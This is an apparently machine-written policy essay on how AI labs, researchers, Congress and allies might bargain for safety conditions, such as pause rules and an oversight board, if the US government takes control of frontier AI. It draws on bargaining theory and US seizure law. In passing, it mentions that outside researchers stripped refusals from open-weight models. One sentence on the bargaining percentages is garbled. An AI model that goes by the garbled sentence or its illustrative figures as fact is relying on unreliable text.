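# Bargaining for safety conditions when a government takes control of AI labs

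## What government consolidation of AI labs means and which conditions are at stake

Government consolidation of AI labs happens when a state gains decisive control over the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The state can gain control through contracts, legal orders, ownership or a single state-run project. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a government that wants control needs things other people have, and some of those people may want limits on what the government does next. A safety condition is a binding restriction or duty on a state-controlled AI effort that the state accepts in exchange for cooperation.

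Four groups have something to trade. Companies have the trained models, the computing infrastructure and the teams that run both. Researchers have skills and working knowledge that nobody can copy from a disk. Legislators vote on the money and legal powers that a large state project would need. Allied governments have chips and chipmaking equipment, and can give or refuse consent to joint arrangements. How much each group can ask for depends on what the state would lose without it.

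The United States is the main case because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other leading developers are private American companies, and their government still has to ask them for much of what it wants. Its framework for reviewing new models before release is voluntary, and companies do not need official approval to publish a model, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). In China, rules in force since 2023 require companies to complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organizations to assist state intelligence work. A Chinese firm can lobby or delay, but it has little legal ground for refusing and no independent legislature or court to turn to. Chinese labs matter in the American bargaining mostly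 as rivals whose progress officials cite as a reason for haste.

### Forms of control, from weakest to strongest

The mildest form of consolidation is a contract. A government that buys access to a model can negotiate how it may use the model, and may press for an "any lawful use" clause, which permits any legal use even if the developer's own policy forbids it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over such terms. A contract by itself gives the state a say over its own use of a model, but not over what the company trains next or whom else it serves.

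Pre-release review goes a little further, because officials see a model before the public does. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had had such partnerships since 2024 and renegotiated them to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

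An executive order on June 2 then directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for dealing with the developers of "covered frontier models", alongside measures on cybersecurity and cybercrime, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). WilmerHale told its clients that they had to decide whether, when and on what terms to take part. The leading companies agreed to a framework at the White House in early August, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the companies got anything in return.

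An equity stake makes the government a part-owner. How much control it gains depends on the size of the stake and whether the shares carry votes. With a small stake, the government receives dividends and can perhaps get managers to listen to its views, while with a large block of voting shares it can stop decisions that managers want to take.

Compulsory orders take away the company's right to refuse while leaving its owners in place. A footnote in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) raises the possibility that the government could use the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel and prioritize supplies for national defense, to monopolize the computing power that frontier training needs. This would stop private frontier training without nationalizing any company. It is disputed whether the courts and Congress would allow this.

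Outright ownership makes the state responsible for the whole firm, including its debts, customers and consumer products. The most extreme option is a single state project, in which the government would bring models, chips and staff together under its direct control, ending competition between American labs at the frontier. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Security is another motive, as Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, labs may be unable to keep well-resourced states from stealing their model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model.

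The ordering is rough, because a government that owned a lab but left its managers alone might have less control over it than a government that issued strict orders to a lab it didn't own.

### The soft nationalization thesis

Cheng and Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, emphasized this gap between ownership and control in August 2024. They doubted that Washington would step in with a new Manhattan Project, which some forecasters expected at the time. Several companies that controlled frontier labs were worth more than $1 trillion each and had built their long-term plans around the labs' models, and American policymakers had leaned toward private competition since the 1980s. Officials also had no obvious need to own a lab, since they mostly wanted control over the uses of AI that affect national security.

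They predicted "soft nationalization", in which the government would use one policy lever after another as new concerns arose and take full ownership only as a last resort. They sketched thirteen sets of levers, including closer oversight, customer vetting, personnel rules, containment requirements and shareholdings.

Events since then fit the thesis fairly well. Between May and September 2026, the administration obtained testing agreements, issued the order on early access, settled the unpublished framework and had AI executives sign an accord, all without taking over a company. The motives fit less well, because Cheng and Katzke expected national security to drive most of the steps, whereas Trump presented equity stakes in 2026 largely as a way to share AI profits with the public.

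The argument also has a weakness that events in 2026 have not tested. The legal and financial obstacles it lists are those of ordinary politics, and they might deter a government much less if it believed that AI far beyond human ability was close and would settle the balance of power. Soft nationalization would then describe the early years, but not necessarily the later ones.

A gradual takeover makes bargaining harder, even if it stops short of ownership. The state may never ask for everything at once, so the holders may never have a clear occasion to state their terms. Each request is small, and refusing it looks petty.

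### Where things stand in December 2026

The United States has no single state AI project. The nearest thing to a central body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on October 4, about a week after he hosted AI executives at the White House to sign their voluntary accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members named that day were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

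The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the members agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", and did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a system for labs to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. All the duties Stan describes fall on the companies, whereas a safety condition would be a duty the state owes to those whose help it needs.

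Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first pitched the idea of government equity stakes to Trump in early 2025, before the task force existed, according to reporting by the news site NOTUS cited in Ma (2026), *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. In June 2026 Trump said he was discussing a partnership in which "pieces could be given to the American public", and the talks centered on companies handing over shares voluntarily. The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but it had no legal mechanism for doing the same with AI companies, according to Stan (2026), *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. By July Altman was suggesting 5% from each leading company, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

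Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wants ten times as much, with voting rights. His bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, and would place the shares in a sovereign wealth fund. A seven-member commission would vote the shares to "block decisions that hurt the American people", according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

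Altman's version would give the government income but very little control. The Sanders version is a form of consolidation, but the president alone would not hold the veto afterwards. It is less clear how independent the commission would remain.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill, though he joked that he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax" on executives who had frightened the public. Ma quotes his warning that a central government AI would have "totalistic power over information, decision-making, and human behavior", and that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporate and state power that had already begun. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety, security or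 jobs, and that the United States should reject them this time too. Ackerman (2026) supports nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likening AI to a weapon of mass destruction, too dangerous to leave in the hands of oligarchs.

Much of this disagreement is about whom to trust with the technology, but conditions are needed whichever side is right. Even if Ackerman is right that AI resembles such a weapon, a state could still build it carelessly. And if a state project goes ahead over Sacks's objections, binding limits on it could forbid the surveillance and manipulation he fears.

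The government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, and the president has reportedly raised the idea of investing in the chipmaker Nvidia, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. As of December 1, he had not proposed it to the company, and no size or price had been made public, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026). A day later, Primack (2026) wrote in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* that free-market capitalism had been abandoned long before. A stake in Nvidia would not give the government ownership of an AI lab, but many labs depend on Nvidia's chips.

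### What safety conditions would cost the state

The fullest list of candidate conditions comes from Hastings-Woodhouse, who interviewed experts in AI safety and governance about a single US project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The list has seven "safety features":

- channels for reporting danger
- rules for pausing
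- a board with binding authority
- audit and risk monitoring
- an office for intelligence and crisis planning
- a program to develop ways of verifying international agreements
- a plan that limits automated research

Hastings-Woodhouse offers these features as advice to a government. A holder would be asking for them as terms of a deal, so it matters how much speed, secrecy or freedom of action the state would give up for each one. The report does not rank them this way, and the order below is an inference from what each feature requires.

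The easiest conditions to obtain are those that a sensible project leader would want anyway. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list agreed beforehand. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modeled on CRITIC, the US system for critical intelligence, which in its first year cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage. The intelligence office would be separate from the developers, so that nobody building AGI could exaggerate Chinese progress to justify going faster, and it would plan for crises such as stolen weights or an attempted power grab from within. All this would require staff and some uncomfortable meetings.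 Michael's reporting system for the labs suggests that officials like early warning when they are the ones receiving it, so a holder should not need to give up much to get it.

Verification research also requires few concessions from the United States, at least at first. Hastings-Woodhouse would put it in a national laboratory outside the secret core of the project, where staff would need less stringent clearances and could work with foreign partners. The United States would have to concede more later if it signed an agreement and had to let others check its data centers.

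The main drawback of letting bad news out of the chain of command is a loss of secrecy. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a dissent channel that requires the project to resolve complaints as well as record them, with a surrogate to speak for employees who want to stay anonymous. Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to prove when experts disagree about the risk, so the report suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. A special inspector general with technical staff could examine the project from the inside. Inspectors general report to Congress, and reports by the Defense Department's inspector general become public after redaction. Each additional reader increases the risk of espionage, and project leaders who fear embarrassment would have an even stronger objection.

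The board would limit the president's freedom of action. It would be led by civilians and include members who understand catastrophic AI risks. An act of Congress would give it the power to approve or forbid training at a new scale and the use of new models inside the project. That power goes well beyond most precedents. The Interim Committee of 1945 only advised on nuclear policy, and the Energy Department must answer the recommendations of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board but need not accept them. The closest match is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which makes binding rules for reactors. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board to technical safety and leave strategy to others, but admits that the line between them is not clear. The president could halt a training run alone, but the board would make the final decision to resume it. A president who believed that a rival was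 weeks behind would find that restriction especially hard to accept.

Rules for pausing would slow development, probably more than any other condition. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run on suspicion of imminent danger, and would then have to justify the halt to increasingly senior people, starting within about an hour. Work would also stop for review before training, after the first phase of training, before internal use and before each grant of wider access. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe in a given setting, and the board could let work proceed only by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may not be possible in time, so pauses are likely, and concedes that following the protocols would delay AGI until the science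 improves.

The plan for automated research would require a similar sacrifice from the state. It would set a hard limit on how much AI systems may speed up the project's own work, on the reasoning that a thirtyfold acceleration could need thirty times the hours of human review, or more. The sacrifice grows as the systems improve, because the state forgoes more progress by obeying the limit.

How much the state gives up by accepting any of these conditions depends on its leaders' views. For a pause rule, the expected loss is roughly the chance that it stops work the leaders would have continued, multiplied by the length of the stop and the value they place on each month of lead. Leaders who already take the danger seriously give up little by agreeing, because they would have paused in many of the same cases, while those who think the danger is exaggerated or the race is very close give up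 a great deal. A clause that one administration accepts easily may therefore be nearly impossible to get from the next.

The features also depend on one another, some more than others. A board that received no reports would lack the information it needs to vote well. If no board backed the risk team, training could continue even after the team estimated a high chance of disaster. A government could accept reporting, monitoring, crisis planning and verification research, about four of the seven features, and keep almost all of its freedom of action. A holder who lets the state choose from the whole list should expect roughly that result.

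## Where bargaining power comes from and why agreed terms get broken

A holder is any party with something the state needs, and its bargaining power depends on what the state could do without its cooperation. Suppose a state project is worth V to the officials in charge if the holder cooperates. If the holder refuses, the officials turn to their next best option, such as another lab, a weaker model of their own or a legal order, and the project is worth F, the state's fallback. The holder's leverage is the difference, D = V − F.

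Let V be 100 and F be 60, so that D is 40. These numbers, like all the others in the model below, are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real project. The state would refuse any condition that lowered its payoff by more than 40, because it would do better without the holder. A deal is possible for any reduction between zero and 40, but leverage alone does not determine where in that range the two sides will settle.

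### Splitting the gains

The standard answer comes from the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash considered two people who could both gain by working together, and set the value of no cooperation at zero for each. He then set out conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. No other available agreement should be better for both. People in symmetrical positions should gain equally. The agreement should not change if options the two would not have chosen are ruled out, or if either person's satisfaction is measured in different units. The only rule that meets all these conditions is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains.

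Suppose the holder gets zero without a deal, loses nothing by cooperating, and gains from a condition exactly what the state loses by granting it. If the state loses k by granting a condition, the holder gains k and the state gains 40 − k overall. The product of the two gains, k(40 − k), is highest when k is 20, where it equals 400, compared with 300 when k is 10 or 30. The bargain therefore settles on a k of 20, and each side gains 20.

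If the holder loses 10 by cooperating, perhaps because some of its staff would resign, the product becomes (k − 10)(40 − k) and peaks at 25. The holder gets a stronger condition, but its net gain falls to 15. Caring more about safety does not strengthen the condition. If the holder valued every condition at twice what the state loses by granting it, all the products would double and the peak would stay at 20. A holder with strong convictions has to give up something else, such as part of its fee, to get a stronger condition.

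The equal split depends on Nash's assumption that the two sides are equally skilled bargainers who know each other's preferences. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) models each side as choosing how tough to be, with more toughness always raising the risk that talks collapse. The more risk-averse side gets the smaller share. A lab that could not survive losing its government contracts would probably be in that position.

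Time pressure also affects how the two sides split the value of a deal. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), one side makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. If the offer is rejected, bargaining continues after a delay. Each side has a discount factor, the fraction of a deal's value that remains if the deal comes one round later. The side that makes the first offer gets a share of (1 − d2)/(1 − d1d2), where d1 is its own discount factor and d2 is the other side's.

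If both factors are 0.9 and the holder goes first, it gets 53% of the 40, or a condition costing about 21. If officials believe a rival is close behind, so that their factor is only 0.8 while the holder's is 0.95, the holder's share rises to 83%, or a condition costing about 33. If the holder is in a hurry instead and the factors are reversed, its share falls to 21%, or a condition costing about 8. Urgency weakens either side's bargaining position, and a company that is short of cash may feel more urgency than a president does.

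I would not be safe to treat these percentages as forecasts.

Real bargainers also learn from earlier rounds and care about fairness. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave players unequal discount factors, found that both mattered alongside rational calculation, and that players tended to refuse inequitable offers.

### Substitutes and threats

Leverage can disappear when several parties offer the same thing. Suppose three labs have models good enough for the project, and the state needs only one. If one lab refuses, the state signs with another and still gets 100, so a single lab has no leverage. The three labs together have leverage of 40, because the state would fall back to 60 only if all three refused. They could win a condition that lowers the state's payoff by 20 if they all demanded it, but none of them could win it alone.

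Close substitutes weaken a lab's bargaining position nearly as much. If the other labs' models would give the state 90, a lab acting alone has leverage of 10 and can expect to win a condition that leaves the state 5 worse off. The labs would also find it hard to hold a joint position, since each could win the whole contract by dropping the demand. A lab that wants the condition for its own sake loses something by giving in, but it may tell itself that another lab would have given in anyway.

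Holders are in a much stronger position when they supply different necessities. If the project needs a model, chips and money from Congress, and its value falls to 60 if any one is missing, each of the three holders has leverage of 40. They cannot all collect the full 40, because there is only 40 to share. Nash's axioms extend to larger groups, as Rasmusen notes, although no step-by-step model of bargaining among many parties has become standard. If each holder wants a different condition, the product of the four parties' gains is highest when each condition reduces the state's gain by 10. If all three want the same condition, the product is highest when that condition reduces the state's gain by 30, and each holder gets the full benefit. Holders who supply different things therefore do best by agreeing on what to ask for.

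Nash's first model also assumes that neither side can affect the other without its consent. A government can easily harm a company without its consent, for example by cancelling its other contracts. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cases involving threats. Suppose the state can impose a punishment that lowers the holder's payoff by 30 without lowering its own. The holder's fallback is now −30, so it gains k + 30 by accepting a condition of k. The product (k + 30)(40 − k) is largest at k = 5, so the condition shrinks from 20 to 5 even though the state needs the holder as much as before. With a punishment of 40, the condition would fall to zero.

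Punishing a supplier usually hurts the state too. If the state loses 10 by doing it, its fallback drops to 50 and the condition rises to 10. The threat works to the extent that it would hurt the holder more than the state. The holder may also doubt the threat, because once talks have failed the state would lose 10 and gain nothing by carrying it out. That doubt should be weaker if the two will deal with each other again. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated dealings than in Nash's one-off setting. A government deals with the same few labs year after year.

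### Why a state might break a deal it wanted

A holder can bargain well and still lose the condition later. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes the underlying problem between states. Two countries would both save lives and money by settling a dispute, but one of them is growing stronger. It would gladly promise to stay moderate, but once it is stronger it can demand more and its neighbor will have to accept, so the neighbor may prefer to fight while it still can. This is a commitment problem, because both sides know that the growing country will later have reason to break a promise it has reason to make now. The problem can arise even if neither side is greedy or secretive. In Fearon's account, the two understand each other's motives perfectly, and the distrust comes from the shift in power between them.

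The difficulty is greatest when one side must hand over something that gives the other side more bargaining power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defense of Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the advantage to demand more, and Fearon thinks this may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. A lab that hands over its model weights in return for a promise takes a similar risk, although its alternative is refusal rather than war.

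Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in preventive wars, coups and prolonged civil wars. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts so much in one period that the shift exceeds the bargaining surplus, which is the difference between everything there is to divide and what the two sides could each secure alone. One reason Powell gives for why parties may be unable to commit themselves is that one Congress cannot bind another. Courts and a constitution therefore do not remove the problem for American holders.

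The state loses when its promises are unreliable. Suppose a holder would lose 15 by cooperating. The state offers a condition worth 20 to the holder, but half of that value would come after the state could manage without the holder. A holder who expects the state to renege at that point counts only the first 10 and refuses. If the promise had been reliable, the holder would have gained 5 and the state 20. The state could offer more at the start to make up for the doubtful later part, but only up to a limit.

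The risk of a fight also depends on how much each concession shifts the balance of power. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that is itself a source of military strength. If every small concession changes the balance only slightly, they never fight. The rising side makes a series of demands, each of which the other side is just willing to accept. They fight only if a concession can shift the balance sharply, as when a mountain pass changes hands. A transfer of model weights is more like the mountain pass, because a single copy can give the state much of what it needed from the lab. Soft nationalization is closer to the gradual case, which is not very reassuring, since the weaker side avoids a fight by conceding more at every step.

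### Hold-up

Economists call a related problem in business contracts hold-up. One side makes an investment that is worth less outside the relationship, and the other side uses this to demand better terms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give the example of a printer who installs a press for a publisher at $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and $4,000 a day to pay off, so the printer just breaks even. The next best customer would pay $3,500 a day. Once the press is in place, the publisher can plead hard times and cut the payment to just above $3,500, gaining nearly $2,000 a day, and the printer will do no better by leaving.

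The printer can also exploit the publisher by threatening to withdraw the press. The threat is effective even if the withdrawal would be illegal, because a newspaper cannot wait for a court to rule.

A lab could be in either role. If it builds secure data centers for the government or drops foreign customers to satisfy officials, it makes an investment it cannot easily use elsewhere. If the government rebuilds its intelligence systems around that lab's model, the government makes such an investment too. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, explains how these investments can turn a competition among many bidders into an exchange between a few parties. Three labs that were interchangeable at the start may not stay so. If switching labs after a year of integration would leave the state 15 worse off, the chosen lab's leverage has risen from zero to 15.

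A party's leverage over the state can rise or fall over time, depending on whether the state comes to rely on that party or learns to manage without it. Foreign investors usually lose leverage, a pattern that political economists call the obsolescing bargain.

Klein and colleagues treat common ownership as one remedy for hold-up, because a publisher who owns the press no longer has to worry that someone will remove it. If a government bought a lab, the lab's previous owners would lose their bargaining power. Promises made to them at the time of sale would be weak, for reasons Williamson gives when discussing one firm buying another. The buyer may promise to intervene in the acquired firm only when there is a net gain. But the buyer controls the accounts and can misreport the circumstances, and no arbiter knows everything the two sides know. A government that promised to respect a lab's safety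 procedures except in an emergency would likewise decide what counted as an emergency.

A state that buys a company does not acquire the skills of its staff. Klein and colleagues argue that employees whose skills are specific to a machine can still take advantage of the machine's owner. Skilled work is a continuing contribution, which the state needs every month, whereas model weights are a one-off contribution that the lab cannot withdraw once the state has a copy.

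### A test for whether a condition will survive

The state can reconsider the bargain at any time. If it keeps a condition costing k, it gets V − k. If it breaks the condition, the holder withdraws and the state gets F, less any other penalty P, such as a court order or the loss of other suppliers' trust. The state keeps the condition only if V − k is at least as large as F − P. Rearranged, and with t standing for the date, the test is:

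**k ≤ D(t) + P(t)**

At the start D is 40, so a condition that lowers the state's payoff by 20 survives even if P is zero. If the state then hires its own researchers and its fallback rises to 90, D falls to 10 and the condition survives only if P is at least 10.

| State's fallback (F) | Leverage (D) | Smallest P that protects a condition costing 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 |
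| 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 |

Without any penalty, the condition fails as soon as the state's fallback passes 80. The state can ask to renegotiate instead of openly breaking the agreement. An equal split of the remaining 10 would leave a condition that reduces the state's payoff by only 5.

Adding D and P together fits how firms enforce contracts. Klein (1996) argues in *Why Hold-Ups Occur* that businesses combine court enforcement with private sanctions, and that together these set the range of conditions in which a relationship enforces itself. Hold-ups occur when market conditions change enough to push the relationship outside that range. A state changes conditions in this way when it finds a substitute for a holder. Raising P is then the holder's main defense, but the holder has to arrange it while D is still high.

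The test assumes that the holder will notice a breach. If the chance of that is only 50%, the state expects to lose only half of D + P by cheating. The condition costing 20 is then barely safe at the start, when D is 40, and any rise in the fallback would give the state reason to break it. Audits and reporting channels make breaches easier to notice, so they are worth bargaining for even if the holder cares mainly about some other condition.

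The holder must also be willing to withdraw. A lab that would suffer a punishment of 30 for leaving might stay after a breach, and the state would then lose nothing by breaking its word. Finally, k can grow, as it would with a limit on automated research, and the condition could then fail the test even if the holder's leverage did not fall.

### Where the model is too simple

Real governments do not have a single set of values. Powell describes a country with two factions, where the one in power may choose a war that leaves less for everyone because winning would help it stay in office. An administration might similarly break a condition that the country had good reason to keep, if breaking it would look strong before an election. V, F, k and P are therefore better read as values to whoever makes the decision at the time, and an election can change all four.

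Neither side knows the other's numbers, and both have reasons to mislead. Officials gain by pretending that they could manage without a lab, and the lab gains by pretending that it would walk away. Suppose a holder thinks that D is equally likely to be 10 or 40 and can make only one demand. Asking for 10 is safe. Asking for 36 is worth 18 on average, so the holder might reasonably ask for 36 and accept an even chance of no deal. Fearon explains some wars as gambles of this kind, by leaders who do not know how much the other side would tolerate. In his basic model, announcements that leaders lose nothing by making do not reduce the risk, because a bluffing leader would make them too. A lab gives better evidence of its resolve by turning down a lucrative contract than by issuing a statement.

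Some conditions also benefit the state, and for those that officials want anyway, such as early warning, k is close to zero or negative. The harder cases are conditions whose benefits officials do not see. Officials can count the months a pause takes, but the disaster it prevents never appears in any record. Evidence about the danger can partly substitute for leverage. If it persuaded officials that k for a pause rule was 8 rather than 20, the rule would survive with D at 10 and no penalty.

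## What the US government can take without consent

A holder's refusal matters less if officials can take what they want anyway. Legal orders and seizures improve the state's fallback by giving it part of what the holder would have supplied. Excluding the holder from government business gives the state nothing, but it makes refusal worse for the holder, like the punishments in Nash's model of threats.

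### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The government's broadest power to compel companies comes from Title I of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Its priority power lets the president make a capable company accept a defense contract and put it ahead of other work. Its allocation power lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", in the words of the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*.

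A priority order would require a lab to serve the government before other customers when supplying a model it already sells. Agencies regularly use this power, including for software, and *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) treats it as well established. The allocation power is less familiar. Officials used it to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but presidents have otherwise rarely used it since the 1950s.

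The day after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, Rozenshtein argued that the legal answer depends on whether officials want an existing product or a changed one. If they want the same model without the company's usage restrictions, such as a ban on mass surveillance, the government would argue that the weights and capabilities are identical and only the terms of sale differ. The lab would reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms, unless the department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein considers the question open, though the act's broad allocation language arguably favors the government.

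An order to retrain the model is harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) argue in *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* that safety training shapes how a model reasons, so removing it produces a different and less predictable system. The government could answer that the act's definition of services covers the development of critical technology. Some agencies have long held that they can force companies to accept contracts for things the companies do not normally produce. James Baker, a former chief judge of the Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, objects that Congress would need to grant that power clearly. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in early 2026, when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs because the statute behind them did not clearly grant so large a power.

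Forced retraining also raises a free speech question. If a lab's training choices are a form of expression, an order to reverse them would make the company express values it rejects. No court has settled this. The nearest precedent is a 2016 case in which a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. But the FBI relied on a general procedural statute, and Rozenshtein expects the government to have a stronger case under a law Congress wrote to compel production.

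The argument over retraining may matter less than it seems, because officials who had the weights could retrain the model with their own engineers. Outside researchers have often done this to remove refusals from models with downloadable weights. The important dispute would then be whether the government could order a lab to hand over its weights. Rozenshtein does not discuss that case, but the same reasoning suggests that a lab that sells only access to its model could argue that a copy of the weights is an item it does not supply. A lab that already installs its model in customers' data centers would have a weaker argument.

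The act's priority power does not extend to "contracts of employment", so the president cannot use it to make a researcher take or keep a job. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. This requirement might complicate an attempt to take over most of the country's AI chips, though not an order for one lab's model.

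Most of the Defense Production Act expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it, under the extension in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026). A lapse would block new priority contracts but arguably not orders under existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

### Why a doubtful power still helps the state

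A company that defies an order under the act risks criminal penalties. Rozenshtein therefore expects a lab to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. Many disputes would never reach court. Baker observes that the government can sometimes get a result through consultation just by having a power available.

The earlier example, in which the state's payoff is 100 with the lab's cooperation and 60 without it, shows why. Suppose that compulsion would raise the state's payoff without cooperation to 90 if the courts allowed it, and that a failed attempt would leave the state with 55 because of the delay. With an even chance of success, the state's expected payoff from trying is 72.5, and the lab's leverage falls from 40 to 27.5. On these invented numbers, trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is better than one in seven. A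 lab can therefore lose much of its bargaining power even if it has the better legal argument.

Title VII of the act lets the government demand information. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports on training runs and safety tests, in an order that Trump later rescinded. Officials would learn from such reports how far ahead a lab was and how much they would lose without it, so the lab would find it harder to bluff about either. The reports would not give the government a model.

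### Taking property and paying for it

The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Courts read "public use" broadly, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property. Model weights, which most leading labs keep secret, probably count as property too.

The duty to pay compensation constrains the government less than it might seem to. The government can take property before paying for it, because the owner can sue for the money afterwards. Courts generally award market value, based on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. A lab whose weights the government copied would still have its own copy and its customers, so a court might put the loss far below the value of the company. The lab would receive only money, with nothing added for a safety condition it had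 hoped to win, such as a pause rule.

Patents give a holder even less to bargain with. Federal law already lets the government use any patented invention without a license, and the owner can only sue for reasonable compensation.

Buying a frontier lab at market value would be extremely expensive. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion for its stock market listing when Porcaro argued that the government might gain control for much less (*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, 2026). Porcaro starts with an imaginary company that has 100 million shares at $2 each. Taking all of them would cost $200 million, but taking 51% would cost $102 million and be enough to appoint the board.

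Anthropic's planned structure separates votes from money even further. A trust would hold one special share that lets it appoint a majority of the board, and a company belonging to the founders would hold another with 50.1% of the votes. Neither share has a claim to Anthropic's profits or assets. The government could control the company by taking just those two shares, leaving ordinary shareholders with nearly all of its economic value. Porcaro thinks the government would owe some compensation, because control has value, but perhaps far less than $1.4 trillion.

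The argument is clever but easy to overrate. A court could set a high price, reasoning that any private buyer would pay a fortune for control of such a company. Ordinary shareholders could bring their own claims, although Porcaro doubts they would succeed if the government ran the business much as before. Porcaro concedes that the approach would be novel, that judges might distrust it, and that engineers could leave. Still, some labs protect their missions in a way that has a real weakness. A structure that keeps control away from profit-seeking investors also puts it into a small package that a government could take.

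### Why the president needs Congress for a seizure

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, but it does not give the president the authority to take it. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). That April, with a strike about to stop steel production during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman cited no statute authorizing the order and relied on the general powers of the presidency. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3, holding that such an order had to be authorized by an act of Congress or the Constitution.

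Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has been more influential than the majority opinion. Jackson argued that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress. Truman's power was weakest because Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it.

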